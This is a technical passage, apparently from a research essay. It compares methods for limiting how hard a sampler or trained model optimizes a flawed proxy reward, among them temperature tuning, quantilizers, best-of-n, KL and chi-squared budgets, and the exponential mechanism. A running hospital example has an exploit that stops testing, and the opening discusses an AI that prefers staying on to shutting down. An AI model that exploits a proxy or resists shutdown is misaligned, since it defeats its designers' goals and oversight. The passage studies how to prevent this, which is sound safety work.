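But that AI would also make ordinary decisions badly. Suppose it must choose correctly 99% of the time between two options whose utilities differ by d. Its β must be at least (ln 99)/d. If the utility of staying on exceeds that of shutting down by 10d, the odds that it chooses to stay on are at least 99¹⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁰ to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two utility differences, so this version of the objection survives.

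The first participant's reply would work against this version if uncertainty shrank the estimated advantage of staying on to about the size of an ordinary difference. But convergence on empowerment seems to make the shutdown problem worse, since an AI that has shut down can't influence anything. Softmax also favors plans whose value the AI has overestimated, and more strongly as β rises.

Others in these discussions wanted the AI to avoid considering whole regions of possible plans. A critic answered that knowing which plans to exclude would be half of solving alignment. If somebody could exclude the right plans, the protection would survive any rescaling, because a plan with zero probability in the base distribution has zero probability at every temperature.

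### Tuning for score favors colder samplers

Developers often try several temperatures and keep the one that scores best. Pitis proves that an ideal exponential sampler's average reward never falls as β rises, so this procedure favors lower temperatures.

Let J be a sampler's average total reward and H its entropy. An exponential sampler at temperature T maximizes J + T·H. Take a cold sampler with temperature T₁ and a warm one with a higher temperature T₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own temperature:

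J₁ + T₁·H₁ ≥ J₂ + T₁·H₂

J₂ + T₂·H₂ ≥ J₁ + T₂·H₁

Adding the two lines and canceling gives (T₂ − T₁)·(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the warm sampler has at least as much entropy as the cold one. The first line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ T₁·(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the cold sampler has at least as much reward. The argument also works with a KL penalty in place of the entropy.

J is the proxy reward, and the true value to the designers may move in the opposite direction. Suppose a good hospital plan has a true value of 1, stopping the testing has a true value of −1, and the other plans have a true value of 0.

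| β | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.109 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.360 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 9.508 | −0.938 |

The true value peaks near β = 0.23, but developers who see only the proxy would choose the highest β they tried.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes how fast this pressure grows. To bring the average reward within ε of the best possible, developers have to reduce the KL coefficient roughly in proportion to ε, so halving the shortfall means halving the coefficient, which doubles β. A penalty this weak may also fail to protect good answers during training. With the standard REINFORCE algorithm, the probability of the best responses can fall exponentially before the penalty starts to pull the model back strongly.

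Molecule designers have a similar reason to raise the exponent in proportional sampling. According to *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), molecules that bind ten times as strongly can be more than a thousand times rarer. If they are exactly a thousand times rarer, an exponent of 1 gives them 1% as much total probability as the ordinary molecules. An exponent of 3 gives the two groups equal total probability.

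Real training doesn't always work best at the coldest setting. *GFlowRL* reports that accuracy peaked at β = 8 in its tests. Developers may stop raising β once accuracy peaks, but that peak is unrelated to the point at which exploits become common.

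## Fixing selection strength by rank or by a divergence budget

Developers can control how strongly a sampler favors high scores without choosing a temperature. They can select outputs by rank or limit how far the sampler may move from the base distribution. Changing the units of the scores doesn't affect the result of either method.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might, for example, weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presented the quantilizer as Jessica Taylor's alternative to maximizing expected utility.

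A quantilizer ranks outputs from the highest score to the lowest, keeps them in that order until their base probabilities total q, and discards the rest. If the last output would take the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only the part of that output's probability that fits. It then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to one.

At q = 0.1, the hospital keeps its top 100 plans, which are the 99 good ones and the exploit. Each has a 1% chance of being picked, so the quantilizer stops the testing 1% of the time and picks a good plan the other 99%.

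No output's density ratio can exceed 1/q, because the quantilizer either discards base probability or divides it by q. Now let c(x) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

E_p[c] = Σ p(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ [b(x)/q]·c(x) = E_b[c]/q

At q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times its value under the base distribution, even if nobody knows the costs.

No sampler with this guarantee has a higher average score than a quantilizer. The guarantee holds for every possible cost, including a cost of 1 on a single output and 0 on all others, so it limits each output's density ratio to 1/q. Under that limit, the average score is highest when the top-scoring output gets as much probability as the limit allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

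A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. Squaring the hospital's scores turns 0, 1 and 10 into 0, 1 and 100, but the top 100 plans are the same. When a plan's results are uncertain, this holds only if we transform the plan's final score, after averaging over its results. A certain 1 beats a 20% chance of 3 on average, but if we square the results before averaging, the gamble scores higher, 1.8 to 1. Positive affine transformations preserve the order at either stage.

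The quantilizer's guarantee may fail if hidden costs can be negative. Suppose every plan in the hospital's top tenth has a hidden harm of 90 points, and every other plan has a hidden benefit of 10. The average hidden cost in the base distribution is zero, but the quantilizer at q = 0.1 loses 90 points every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that a quantilizer has the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If only hidden harms have an upper limit, either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the score has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

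Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on how far it leaned. Reward-maximizing agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks and got lower true scores than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, which may explain the mismatch with the theory.

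A quantilizer is easy to run when q is large. We can draw from the base distribution until an output's score passes the threshold, which takes about 1/q draws. When q is one in a million, this means about a million draws per output, which takes a lot of compute. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

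### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is much more common in practice. It draws n outputs independently from the base distribution b and returns the one with the highest score. It can return x only if x is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n·b(x), so the density ratio relative to b is at most n.

With n = 10, the hospital stops the testing whenever the exploit is among the ten plans drawn, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%. About 35% of the time, all ten plans change nothing. The remaining 64% of the time, it gets a good plan.

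The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. To see why, let v be an output's percentile under the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, with ties broken at random. Base draws have percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is below v only if all n are, which has probability vⁿ, so its density at v is n·vⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two distributions of v is the average of log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n draws, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log v], where E[log v] = −1/n. Since v determines the output, the KL divergence between the outputs can't be larger.

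For n = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the hospital's sampler moves only 0.89 nats because 900 of its plans are tied. The formula can also overstate the change when a few outputs are very common. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound, which averages the logarithm of [1 − (1 − b(x))ⁿ]/b(x). If a language model gives each of two answers half the time, this bound is 0.69 nats for n = 10.

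### Quantile rewards

A developer can also use ranks when training a model as an exponential sampler, by replacing each reward with its percentile v(x) and sampling with probability proportional to b(x)·exp(β·v(x)). Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the original reward doesn't change v, so it doesn't change the sampler.

This also makes the normalizing constant known. If there are no ties, the percentiles are uniform under the base distribution whatever the reward model or the prompt, so

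Z = ∫₀¹ exp(β·v) dv = (exp(β) − 1)/β

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this formula to train language models. The ideal sampler satisfies log[p(x)/b(x)] = β·v(x) − log Z, so once Z is known, a model can learn the right-hand side from one scored answer at a time. Earlier methods of this kind compared pairs of answers to make Z cancel. Estimating Z from raw rewards is often infeasible because a few rare, high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 10, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples.

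With quantile rewards, β means the same thing on every task. The best output's density ratio is exp(β)/Z = β/(1 − exp(−β)), which is almost exactly β once β is 10 or more. So β = 10 makes the best outputs about ten times as likely, as do best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1. An output becomes more likely than before only if its percentile is above (log Z)/β, which is 0.77 at β = 10, 0.95 at β = 100 and 0.99 at β = 1,000.

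If the reward is the logarithm of the percentile v, the weight is exp(β·log v) = v^β, which is exactly the weight for best-of-n with n = β + 1. Near the top of the ranking, log v is almost the same as v − 1, so plain percentiles give nearly the same sampler. In preliminary experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, the logarithmic version performed slightly worse than plain percentiles.

They trained 225 models with each of four methods. On LeetCode programming problems, their method passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs, and 20.9% for the starting model. On a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, their models based on Llama 8B won 50.6% of comparisons after training on one dataset and 49.8% after training on another, compared with 49.2% and 47.0% for the best rival method. With a Mistral model, their method led by 0.4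 percentage points on one dataset and tied on the other.

These results show that training on percentiles works well, but they don't isolate the effect of using ranks, because the rival methods differed in other ways too. The new method also favored long answers less than DPO did. This probably comes from using the reward model's scores directly, since a rival method that used raw differences in reward had the same advantage.

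The percentiles in these experiments were rough estimates. For one chat dataset, Matrenok and colleagues compared each training answer with a single answer from the original model, so the estimated percentile was always 0 or 1. Most of their best models used weak KL penalties. In their tests of penalty strength, performance was best at β ≈ 333, which corresponds to roughly best-of-334.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, used the same idea, counting a tie as half a win. They first sampled 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between raw scores and ranks differed from prompt to prompt. With raw scores, a single β would therefore select more strongly on some prompts than on others. At a given KL divergence, their models trained on percentiles beat the original model on helpfulness and harmlessness more often than models trained with rival methods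 did. On summarization, the methods were about level.

Balashankar and colleagues also adapted the percentile reward to how people would use the model. If users will take the best of four answers, for example, the reward should favor the very top of the ranking. In that case exp(10·v) worked well, improving best-of-four win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. To protect against attackers who try repeatedly and keep the worst answer, they used −exp(−10·v), which penalizes the bottom of the ranking most heavily and improved the corresponding win rates by up to 5%. Converting rewards to percentiles removes the original units, but the designer still has to choose how strongly to favor one rank over another, and each of these functions is one such choice.

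Sampling error limits the precision of selection by percentile. With 100 reference answers per prompt, the bound in *InfAlign* guarantees only that all the estimated percentiles are within about 0.14 of their true values, with 95% confidence. An error of that size would change an output's weight by a factor of 3.9 at β = 10 and by almost 800,000 at β = 100.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. At β = 10, counting each tie as half a win gives the hospital's exploit a probability of 1.5%. Counting each tie as a full win reduces this to 0.23%, mostly because the 900 plans that change nothing move up to the 90th percentile. Matrenok and colleagues calculate Z separately when there are only a few possible rewards.

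### KL budgets

A KL budget keeps the information in the sizes of the rewards but sets the strength of selection without using their units. The developers choose a limit κ in nats and solve

maximize E_p[u(x)] subject to KL(p‖b) ≤ κ

Maximizing expected reward under a limit on KL divergence gives an exponential sampler. The divergence grows with β, so the limit determines β unless the limit is loose enough to let the sampler choose the best output every time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust the KL coefficient during training to keep the divergence near a target.

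If we replace u with a·u + c, the average reward becomes a·E_p[u] + c. The same distribution is still best, because the divergence limit doesn't involve u and the new averages rank all distributions in the same order. The inverse temperature therefore becomes β/a.

With κ = 0.5, the hospital's β is about 0.502, and the sampler stops the testing 12.5% of the time. If the hospital multiplies its scores by 100, β falls to 0.00502 and the sampler still stops the testing 12.5% of the time. Other increasing transformations, such as squaring the scores, can still change the result.

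| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Change nothing | Good plans | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0% | 99% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.89 | 35% | 64% | 1.0% |
| KL budget of 0.5 | 0.50 | 74% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| KL budget of 2.3 | 2.30 | 47% | 10% | 43% |

The last sampler in the table stops the testing 43 times as often as the quantilizer, even though both have the same KL divergence from the base distribution. A KL budget removes the effect of the reward's units, but the exploit's score of 10 still counts ten times as much as a good plan's score of 1.

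We can also bound the probability of any bad event B. Let s be its probability under the sampler and t its probability under the base distribution. Sorting the outputs into just two groups, bad and not bad, can't increase the KL divergence, so

s·log(s/t) + (1 − s)·log[(1 − s)/(1 − t)] ≤ κ

For t = 0.001 and κ = 0.5, this gives s ≤ 12.7%, so the hospital's sampler, at 12.5%, is almost as bad as the budget allows. A simpler but weaker bound, s ≤ (κ + log 2)/log(1/t), gives 17.3%.

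Because of the logarithm in that formula, making an exploit much rarer helps little. If the exploit's base probability were one in a million, a budget of 0.5 nats would still allow a probability of 5.1%, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would allow at most one in 100,000.

### Invariant samplers can still be unsafe

A maximizer also makes the same choice after any increasing transformation of the reward, and it stops the testing every time. Best-of-10,000 is as invariant as best-of-10, but it chooses the exploit 99.995% of the time. Invariance prevents a change of units from accidentally making a sampler more selective, but it doesn't make any particular level of selection safe.

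Selection by rank can build up over repeated rounds, as it can with a KL penalty. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model between rounds of training, because percentiles become less informative once a model far outperforms its starting point. But taking the best of ten outputs, each already the best of ten, is the same as best-of-100. After three such rounds, the hospital has a best-of-1,000 sampler, which stops the testing 63% of the time.

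A series of decisions causes a similar problem. If a system quantilizes three decisions separately at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole sequences at the same q would limit this factor to ten. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

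### Heavy-tailed proxies

KL budgets have a more serious weakness when extreme scores are too common. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score z eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of z. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution and has a finite mean, then for any KL budget above zero and any target score, some distribution within the budget has an average proxy reward above the target.

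The proof works by raising the probability of extremely high scores by a tiny amount. Suppose the chance of a score above z is 1/z³ for any z above 1. Scores above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If we raise this to 10⁻⁵ and lower the other probabilities slightly, these scores add at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10 points to the average. The KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × log(10¹³) ≈ 0.0003 nats.

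We can gain even more with a smaller divergence by going further into the tail. Raising the probability of scores above a billion from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻⁶ adds at least 1,000 points to the average score, with a divergence of about 0.00005 nats. In general, the divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the density ratio, and in a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than the score.

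The true value may not rise at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has a light tail, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is tiny, so almost all the gain in proxy reward must be error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. In such cases no exponential sampler exists, because the average of exp(β·u) is infinite for every β above zero.

The theorem shows that these distributions exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models and mostly found light ones. For one of the models, Starling 7B, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to normally distributed. Scores for random strings of words and symbols were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards and found some, but these were so improbable that using the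 best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

Light-tailed error is reassuring only under further assumptions. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate independence. They conclude that KL penalties can't fully explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

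Selecting by rank avoids the runaway reward, because the density ratio can't exceed 1/q or n however high a score is. But it doesn't guarantee a higher true value. A quantilizer samples from the base distribution conditional on the score being above a threshold, a case that Kwa and colleagues also analyze. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because high scores are then mostly due to error.

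In one case they analyze, this happens with light tails. True values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for plans more than one standard deviation from the average and have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The very highest scores then come from near-average plans with large errors, so raising the threshold eventually eliminates the benefit of selection.

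### Chi-squared limits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes limiting the chi-squared divergence, χ²(p‖b), which is the sampler's average density ratio minus one. It penalizes very large density ratios much more than KL divergence does, because it averages the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms.

They start from the idea that designers usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behavior, so they assume a positive correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward under the base distribution. They define reward hacking as a case where optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base distribution does.

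Let G_true be the sampler's gain in average true reward over the base distribution, divided by the standard deviation of true reward under the base distribution. Let G_proxy be the same for the proxy. Then

G_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

To prove this, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base distribution. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base distribution. Averaging over the sampler's outputs gives G_proxy = ρ·G_true + √(1 − ρ²)·E_p[error]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error to √χ², and rearranging gives the result. Because the gains are in standard deviations, rescaling either reward does not change the result.

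Now suppose the hospital sets a chi-squared limit of 1. Within this limit, the sampler with the highest average proxy reward has a density ratio of 1 + (u − ū)/σ, where ū and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores under the base distribution. This is proportional sampling, here with 0.32 points added to every score. So a chi-squared limit fixes the zero point of proportional sampling, as a KL budget fixes β. With looser limits, the lowest-scoring outputs may get zero probability.

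This sampler stops the testing 2.4% of the time and chooses a good plan 30% of the time. If a good plan has a true value of 1, the exploit −1 and the rest 0, then ρ is about 0.60 and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 0.60. An exponential sampler with the same KL divergence, 0.22 nats, stops the testing 6.5% of the time, and the plans it chooses have a lower average true value than plans chosen at random.

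The limits also differ in how they constrain rare exploits. Under a chi-squared limit C, a bad event with base probability t has probability at most t + √(C·t), so this maximum shrinks with the square root of t.

| Base probability of the exploit | Maximum for q = 0.1 or best-of-10 | Maximum for χ² ≤ 1 | Maximum for KL ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
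| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.003% | 3.1% |

If the proxy's variance is finite, a chi-squared limit also prevents the runaway rewards of heavy-tailed proxies, because the average proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small grid world. Without any penalty, the system hacked its proxy in all five. They compared chi-squared and KL penalties, as well as two ways of measuring divergence. The usual way measures how differently the system acts in a given situation. The alternative measures differences in how often it ends up in each situation, which matters because small changes in each insulin dose can add up to a dangerous blood sugar level.

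In the insulin task, the base policy had a true reward of −72,600. Penalizing differences between actions gave no improvement with either KL or chi-squared divergence. Penalizing differences in the situations reached improved the reward to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared, so the choice of what to measure mattered more in this task than the choice of divergence. For the chatbot, where the two ways of measuring are equivalent, the true reward rose from 16.37 to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared, but fell to 9.16 without a penalty. In the pandemic task, KL did slightly better than chi-squared.

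These figures use the penalty strength that gives the highest true reward in each case. Developers can't see the true reward, so they would have to rely on the theorem and set the penalty coefficient to σ·√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. They would need to estimate ρ, for example by having people carefully judge a sample of ordinary outputs.

### What ranks discard

Selecting by rank uses only the order of the scores. This protects against false high scores, but it also ignores the size of real breakthroughs. If the hospital's score of 10 belonged to a real cure instead of an exploit, the quantilizer at q = 0.1 would still choose it only 1% of the time.

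Percentiles can also exaggerate trivial differences. If a model's answers to one prompt all score between 0.501 and 0.502, their percentiles still run from 0 to 1, and the sampler selects among them as strongly as if they ranged from terrible to excellent. When the differences are mostly noise, this reduces variety without improving the answers.

Some tasks depend on extreme results. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers limit the rewards to a fixed range, the system has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with percentiles and suggest applying a further function to restore a more suitable shape. But choosing that function again requires a judgment about how much better one output is than another.

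### Choosing q, n or the budget

Developers still have to set the selection strength in each of these methods. With best-of-n, available compute often limits n, but that limit does not depend on how reliable the reward is. Developers who tune q, n or κ for the highest proxy score will tend toward stronger selection, as they do when they tune β.

One researcher has proposed on an alignment forum that developers set q from a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on how wrong the proxy is on average for ordinary outputs. A simple version assumes that the average of |u − V| under the base distribution is at most ε, where V is the true value on the same scale as u. Since this error is a nonnegative cost, the quantilizer can increase it by a factor of at most 1/q, so

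E_p[V] ≥ E_p[u] − ε/q

The developers then choose the q with the highest right-hand side. Rescaling u and V together rescales ε too, so the best q stays the same. Taylor used a similar argument in a post that GreaterWrong dates to January 2016. The newer proposal allows for uncertainty about the whole true utility function, and sometimes cuts off the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom.

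In the hospital example, only the exploit has an error. Its score is 10 and its true value is −1, so the average error is 0.001 × 11 = 0.011. With ε = 0.011, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees an average true value of 0.98.

| Error bound ε | Best q | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.009 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Between 0.009 and 0.109 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Above 0.109 | 1 | 0.1% |

The rule gives the same sensible answer over a wide range of error estimates, but the true error is near the bottom of that range. The hospital would choose the exploit every time if it underestimated the error by a fifth, and would stop selecting altogether if it used a bound ten times too high. Bounds derived from theory can be quite loose. The forum proposal cites one for an image classifier that guaranteed an error rate of at most about 16% when the estimated true rate was 1.8%.

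Testing a sample of plans gives a tighter estimate but can easily miss rare errors. If the hospital carefully checked 100 plans drawn from the base distribution, there would be a 90% chance of missing the exploit. The measured error would then be zero, and if the hospital used this figure as ε, it would set q to 0.001. A valid bound has to allow for errors that weren't in the sample, which requires either a much larger sample or a limit on how bad an unseen error could be.

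## Setting the temperature from range, spread, uncertainty or error

Exponential sampling depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so temperature has the same units as reward. If the temperature always scales in proportion to the rewards, changing the units of reward doesn't change the sampling probabilities.

To do this, the hospital needs a measure S of the scale of its rewards. Multiplying every reward by a must multiply S by a, and adding a constant to every reward must leave S unchanged. The hospital can set β = k/S, where k is a plain number. Unlike selection by rank, this rule accounts for how much better one plan is than another.

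### Range and standard deviation

Two choices for S are the range of the scores and their standard deviation under the base distribution. For the thousand plans, the range is 10 and the standard deviation is 0.43. With k = 1, using the range gives β = 0.1, and the sampler stops the testing 0.27% of the time. Using the standard deviation gives β = 2.3, and the sampler stops the testing more than 99.9% of the time. Neither result changes if the hospital switches units, so invariance is not a reason to prefer one rule to the other.

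Under the range rule, no plan's density ratio can exceed e^k, which is 2.7 at k = 1, because no two plans' rewards can differ by more than the full range. The standard deviation rule has no such limit. If rewards were normally distributed under the base distribution, k = 1 would give a KL divergence of exactly 0.5 nats, a modest amount of selection. But the hospital's scores are far from normal. The exploit is 23 standard deviations above the average, and the divergence is 6.9 nats.

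Rarity makes this worse, because the standard deviation rule gives a rarer exploit a larger boost, which more than makes up for its rarity. Suppose one output has base probability b and scores far above all the others, which are about equal. Its advantage is then about 1/√b standard deviations, however large the raw gap is. That is about 32 standard deviations at b = 1/1,000 and 1,000 at b = 1/1,000,000.

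Both rules also depend on which plans are on the list:

| List of plans | Rule | β | Good plans | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit not yet found | Range | 1 | 23% | – |
| Exploit not yet found | Standard deviation | 3.3 | 76% | – |
| Original list | Range | 0.1 | 10.8% | 0.27% |
| Original list | Standard deviation | 2.3 | about 0% | over 99.9% |
| One more plan, scoring −1,000 | Range | 0.001 | 9.9% | 0.10% |
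| One more plan, scoring −1,000 | Standard deviation | 0.03 | 10.2% | 0.14% |

Under the range rule, discovering the exploit roughly halves the good plans' probability, even though the sampler hardly ever picks the exploit. Adding a terrible plan, perhaps because of a typing error, makes both samplers almost random. The odds between two plans can change when a third one appears, which is a drawback of invariance that Pitis's axioms imply.

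Statisticians often handle outliers with a more robust measure of spread, such as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. Here 90% of the plans score zero, so the interquartile range is also zero and the hospital can't divide by it.

The range rule's guarantee also requires the true range. If the hospital estimated the range from 100 random plans, it would probably miss the exploit, get a range of 1 and set β to 1. If the exploit later appeared in the list, the sampler would choose it 95% of the time. A safe rule needs a limit that holds for every plan, including unseen ones.

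### The exponential mechanism

Privacy researchers already use a temperature based on such a limit. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) introduced what is now called the exponential mechanism. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Formally, an algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data can't multiply the probability of any result by more than e^ε.

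Smith (2023), in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, a set of lecture notes, explains the mechanism with a vote on a mascot's name. Each voter may approve as many names as they like, and a name's score q is its number of approvals. The sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score, which here is one vote. The mechanism draws a name y with probability proportional to

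exp(ε·q(y)/(2Δ))

The exponential mechanism from differential privacy is an exponential sampler with a uniform base distribution and β = ε/(2Δ), where ε is the privacy parameter and Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. If the scores are vote counts from 1,000 voters and we record them as percentages instead, every score and Δ shrink by a factor of ten. β then grows by a factor of ten, so the sampling probabilities and the privacy guarantee stay the same.

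For the proof, suppose one voter changes their ballot. Each score moves by at most Δ, so each name's weight changes by a factor of at most exp(ε·Δ/(2Δ)) = e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. A name's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε. The 2 in the formula allows for the worst case, in which one name gains a vote while the others lose one.

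Privacy makes the choice somewhat less accurate. With d names, the winner's score is within 2Δ(ln d + t)/ε of the highest score with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). For 100 names, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the chosen name is within 37 votes of the most popular one at least 99% of the time. A gap of 37 votes is small in an election with thousands of voters, but the bound is useless in a class of thirty, where no gap can exceed 30 votes.

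### Sensitivity to what?

For a safety claim, we could let Δ be the largest error in the proxy, so that |u(x) − V(x)| ≤ Δ for every output x, where u is the proxy and V is the true value. The same proof works if we compare the true value and the proxy instead of the values before and after the ballot changed. With β = ε/(2Δ), the probability of any output is within a factor of e^ε of its probability under a sampler that uses the true values at the same β.

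In the hospital example, the exploit scores 10 and has a true value of −1, so Δ is 11. For ε = 1, β is 1/22. The sampler stops the testing 0.16% of the time, compared with 0.10% for a sampler that uses the true values. But it chooses a good plan only 10.3% of the time, barely more than the 9.9% of a random draw. When the worst error is eleven times as large as the benefit of a good plan, a β small enough to limit the effect of the error also leaves the benefit with little effect on the choice.

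A different sensitivity would give a very different temperature. Suppose fifty raters score every plan from 0 to 10, and the proxy is their average. One rater can change an average by at most 0.2 points, so Δ = 0.2. With ε = 1, β is 2.5, and no single dishonest rater can make any plan more than about 2.7 times as likely. McSherry and Talwar value this property because people whose answers have little effect on the outcome have little incentive to lie. Their mechanisms also resist coalitions, since k raters working together can change a probability by a factor of at most e^(kε).

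This guarantee does not help if all the raters make the same mistake. If they all give the exploit a 10 because they see only the fall in reported cases, then at β = 2.5 the sampler chooses it almost every time, even though ε is unchanged and the guarantee about individual raters still holds. So a designer who borrows the exponential mechanism has to bound the error in every plan's score, which is much harder to justify than a bound on one person's vote.

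### Thompson sampling

The exponential mechanism can also be run by adding random noise to every score and choosing the highest total. Smith notes that this gives exactly the same probabilities if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale 2Δ/ε. This scale is the temperature. This suggests letting the noise represent real uncertainty about the scores, which would then set the temperature without anyone having to choose it.

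In Thompson sampling, an agent starts with a prior over how rewarding each action is and updates it as rewards arrive. To choose an action, it draws one set of values from the posterior and takes the action that is best in that draw. It therefore chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is best, which is why O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, also calls the method probability matching.

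The method needs no β. If we multiply all the possible values by ten or add five to them, each draw still has the same best action, so the choices don't change. The same is true for any strictly increasing transformation of the values.

An example from Pitis shows how Thompson sampling differs from exponential sampling. Action A is worth 2 or 5, action B is worth 0 or 4, and the four combinations are equally likely. A is better in three of them, so Thompson sampling chooses it three times as often as B. With a third action C that is always worth 3, A is best in two combinations and B and C in one each, so Thompson sampling chooses A only twice as often as B. In an exponential sampler with fixed values, adding C would not change the odds between A and B.

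Thompson sampling still picks the option with the highest value in each draw, so it protects against a flawed proxy only if the hospital doubts the proxy. If the hospital is certain the proxy is right, the exploit is worth 10 in every draw and the hospital stops the testing every time. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the exploit is worth 10 and an 80% chance that it is worth −1, it will stop the testing 20% of the time.

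The size of a possible loss makes no difference to Thompson sampling. Suppose the bad case is worth −1,000 instead of −1. An agent that maximizes expected value would now always choose a good plan, but Thompson sampling would still choose the dangerous one 20% of the time, because it is still best in 20% of the draws. Thompson sampling is designed for exploration, where an agent can make many choices and learn from its mistakes, so it is a poor way to make a single choice that could be disastrous.

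*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) studies agents whose goal is to match an exponential sampler for an unknown reward function. One of its methods draws a reward function f from the posterior, then samples an action from a base distribution reweighted by exp(β·f). This approaches ordinary Thompson sampling as β grows. The inverse temperature β is part of the agent's goal, so learning more about the rewards doesn't determine it.

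Their results do show how β affects regret, which is the shortfall compared with a learner that knows the rewards from the start, measured here after subtracting the KL penalty. Ignoring constants, their bound on regret after n rounds is the smaller of β·log n and √(n·log n). At a fixed β, regret therefore grows at most logarithmically, but the bound loses this advantage when β exceeds √(n/log n), which is about 33 after 10,000 rounds. These figures apply to a fixed reward scale.

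### K-learning

O'Donoghue derives a temperature from the agent's uncertainty. In the simplest setting, an agent repeatedly chooses among A actions and receives a noisy reward each time. Let μₐ be the unknown average reward of action a. The agent would like to know E[max μₐ], the average value of the best action under its current beliefs. This is hard to calculate, but for any temperature τ above zero,

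E[max μₐ] ≤ τ·log Σₐ E[exp(μₐ/τ)]

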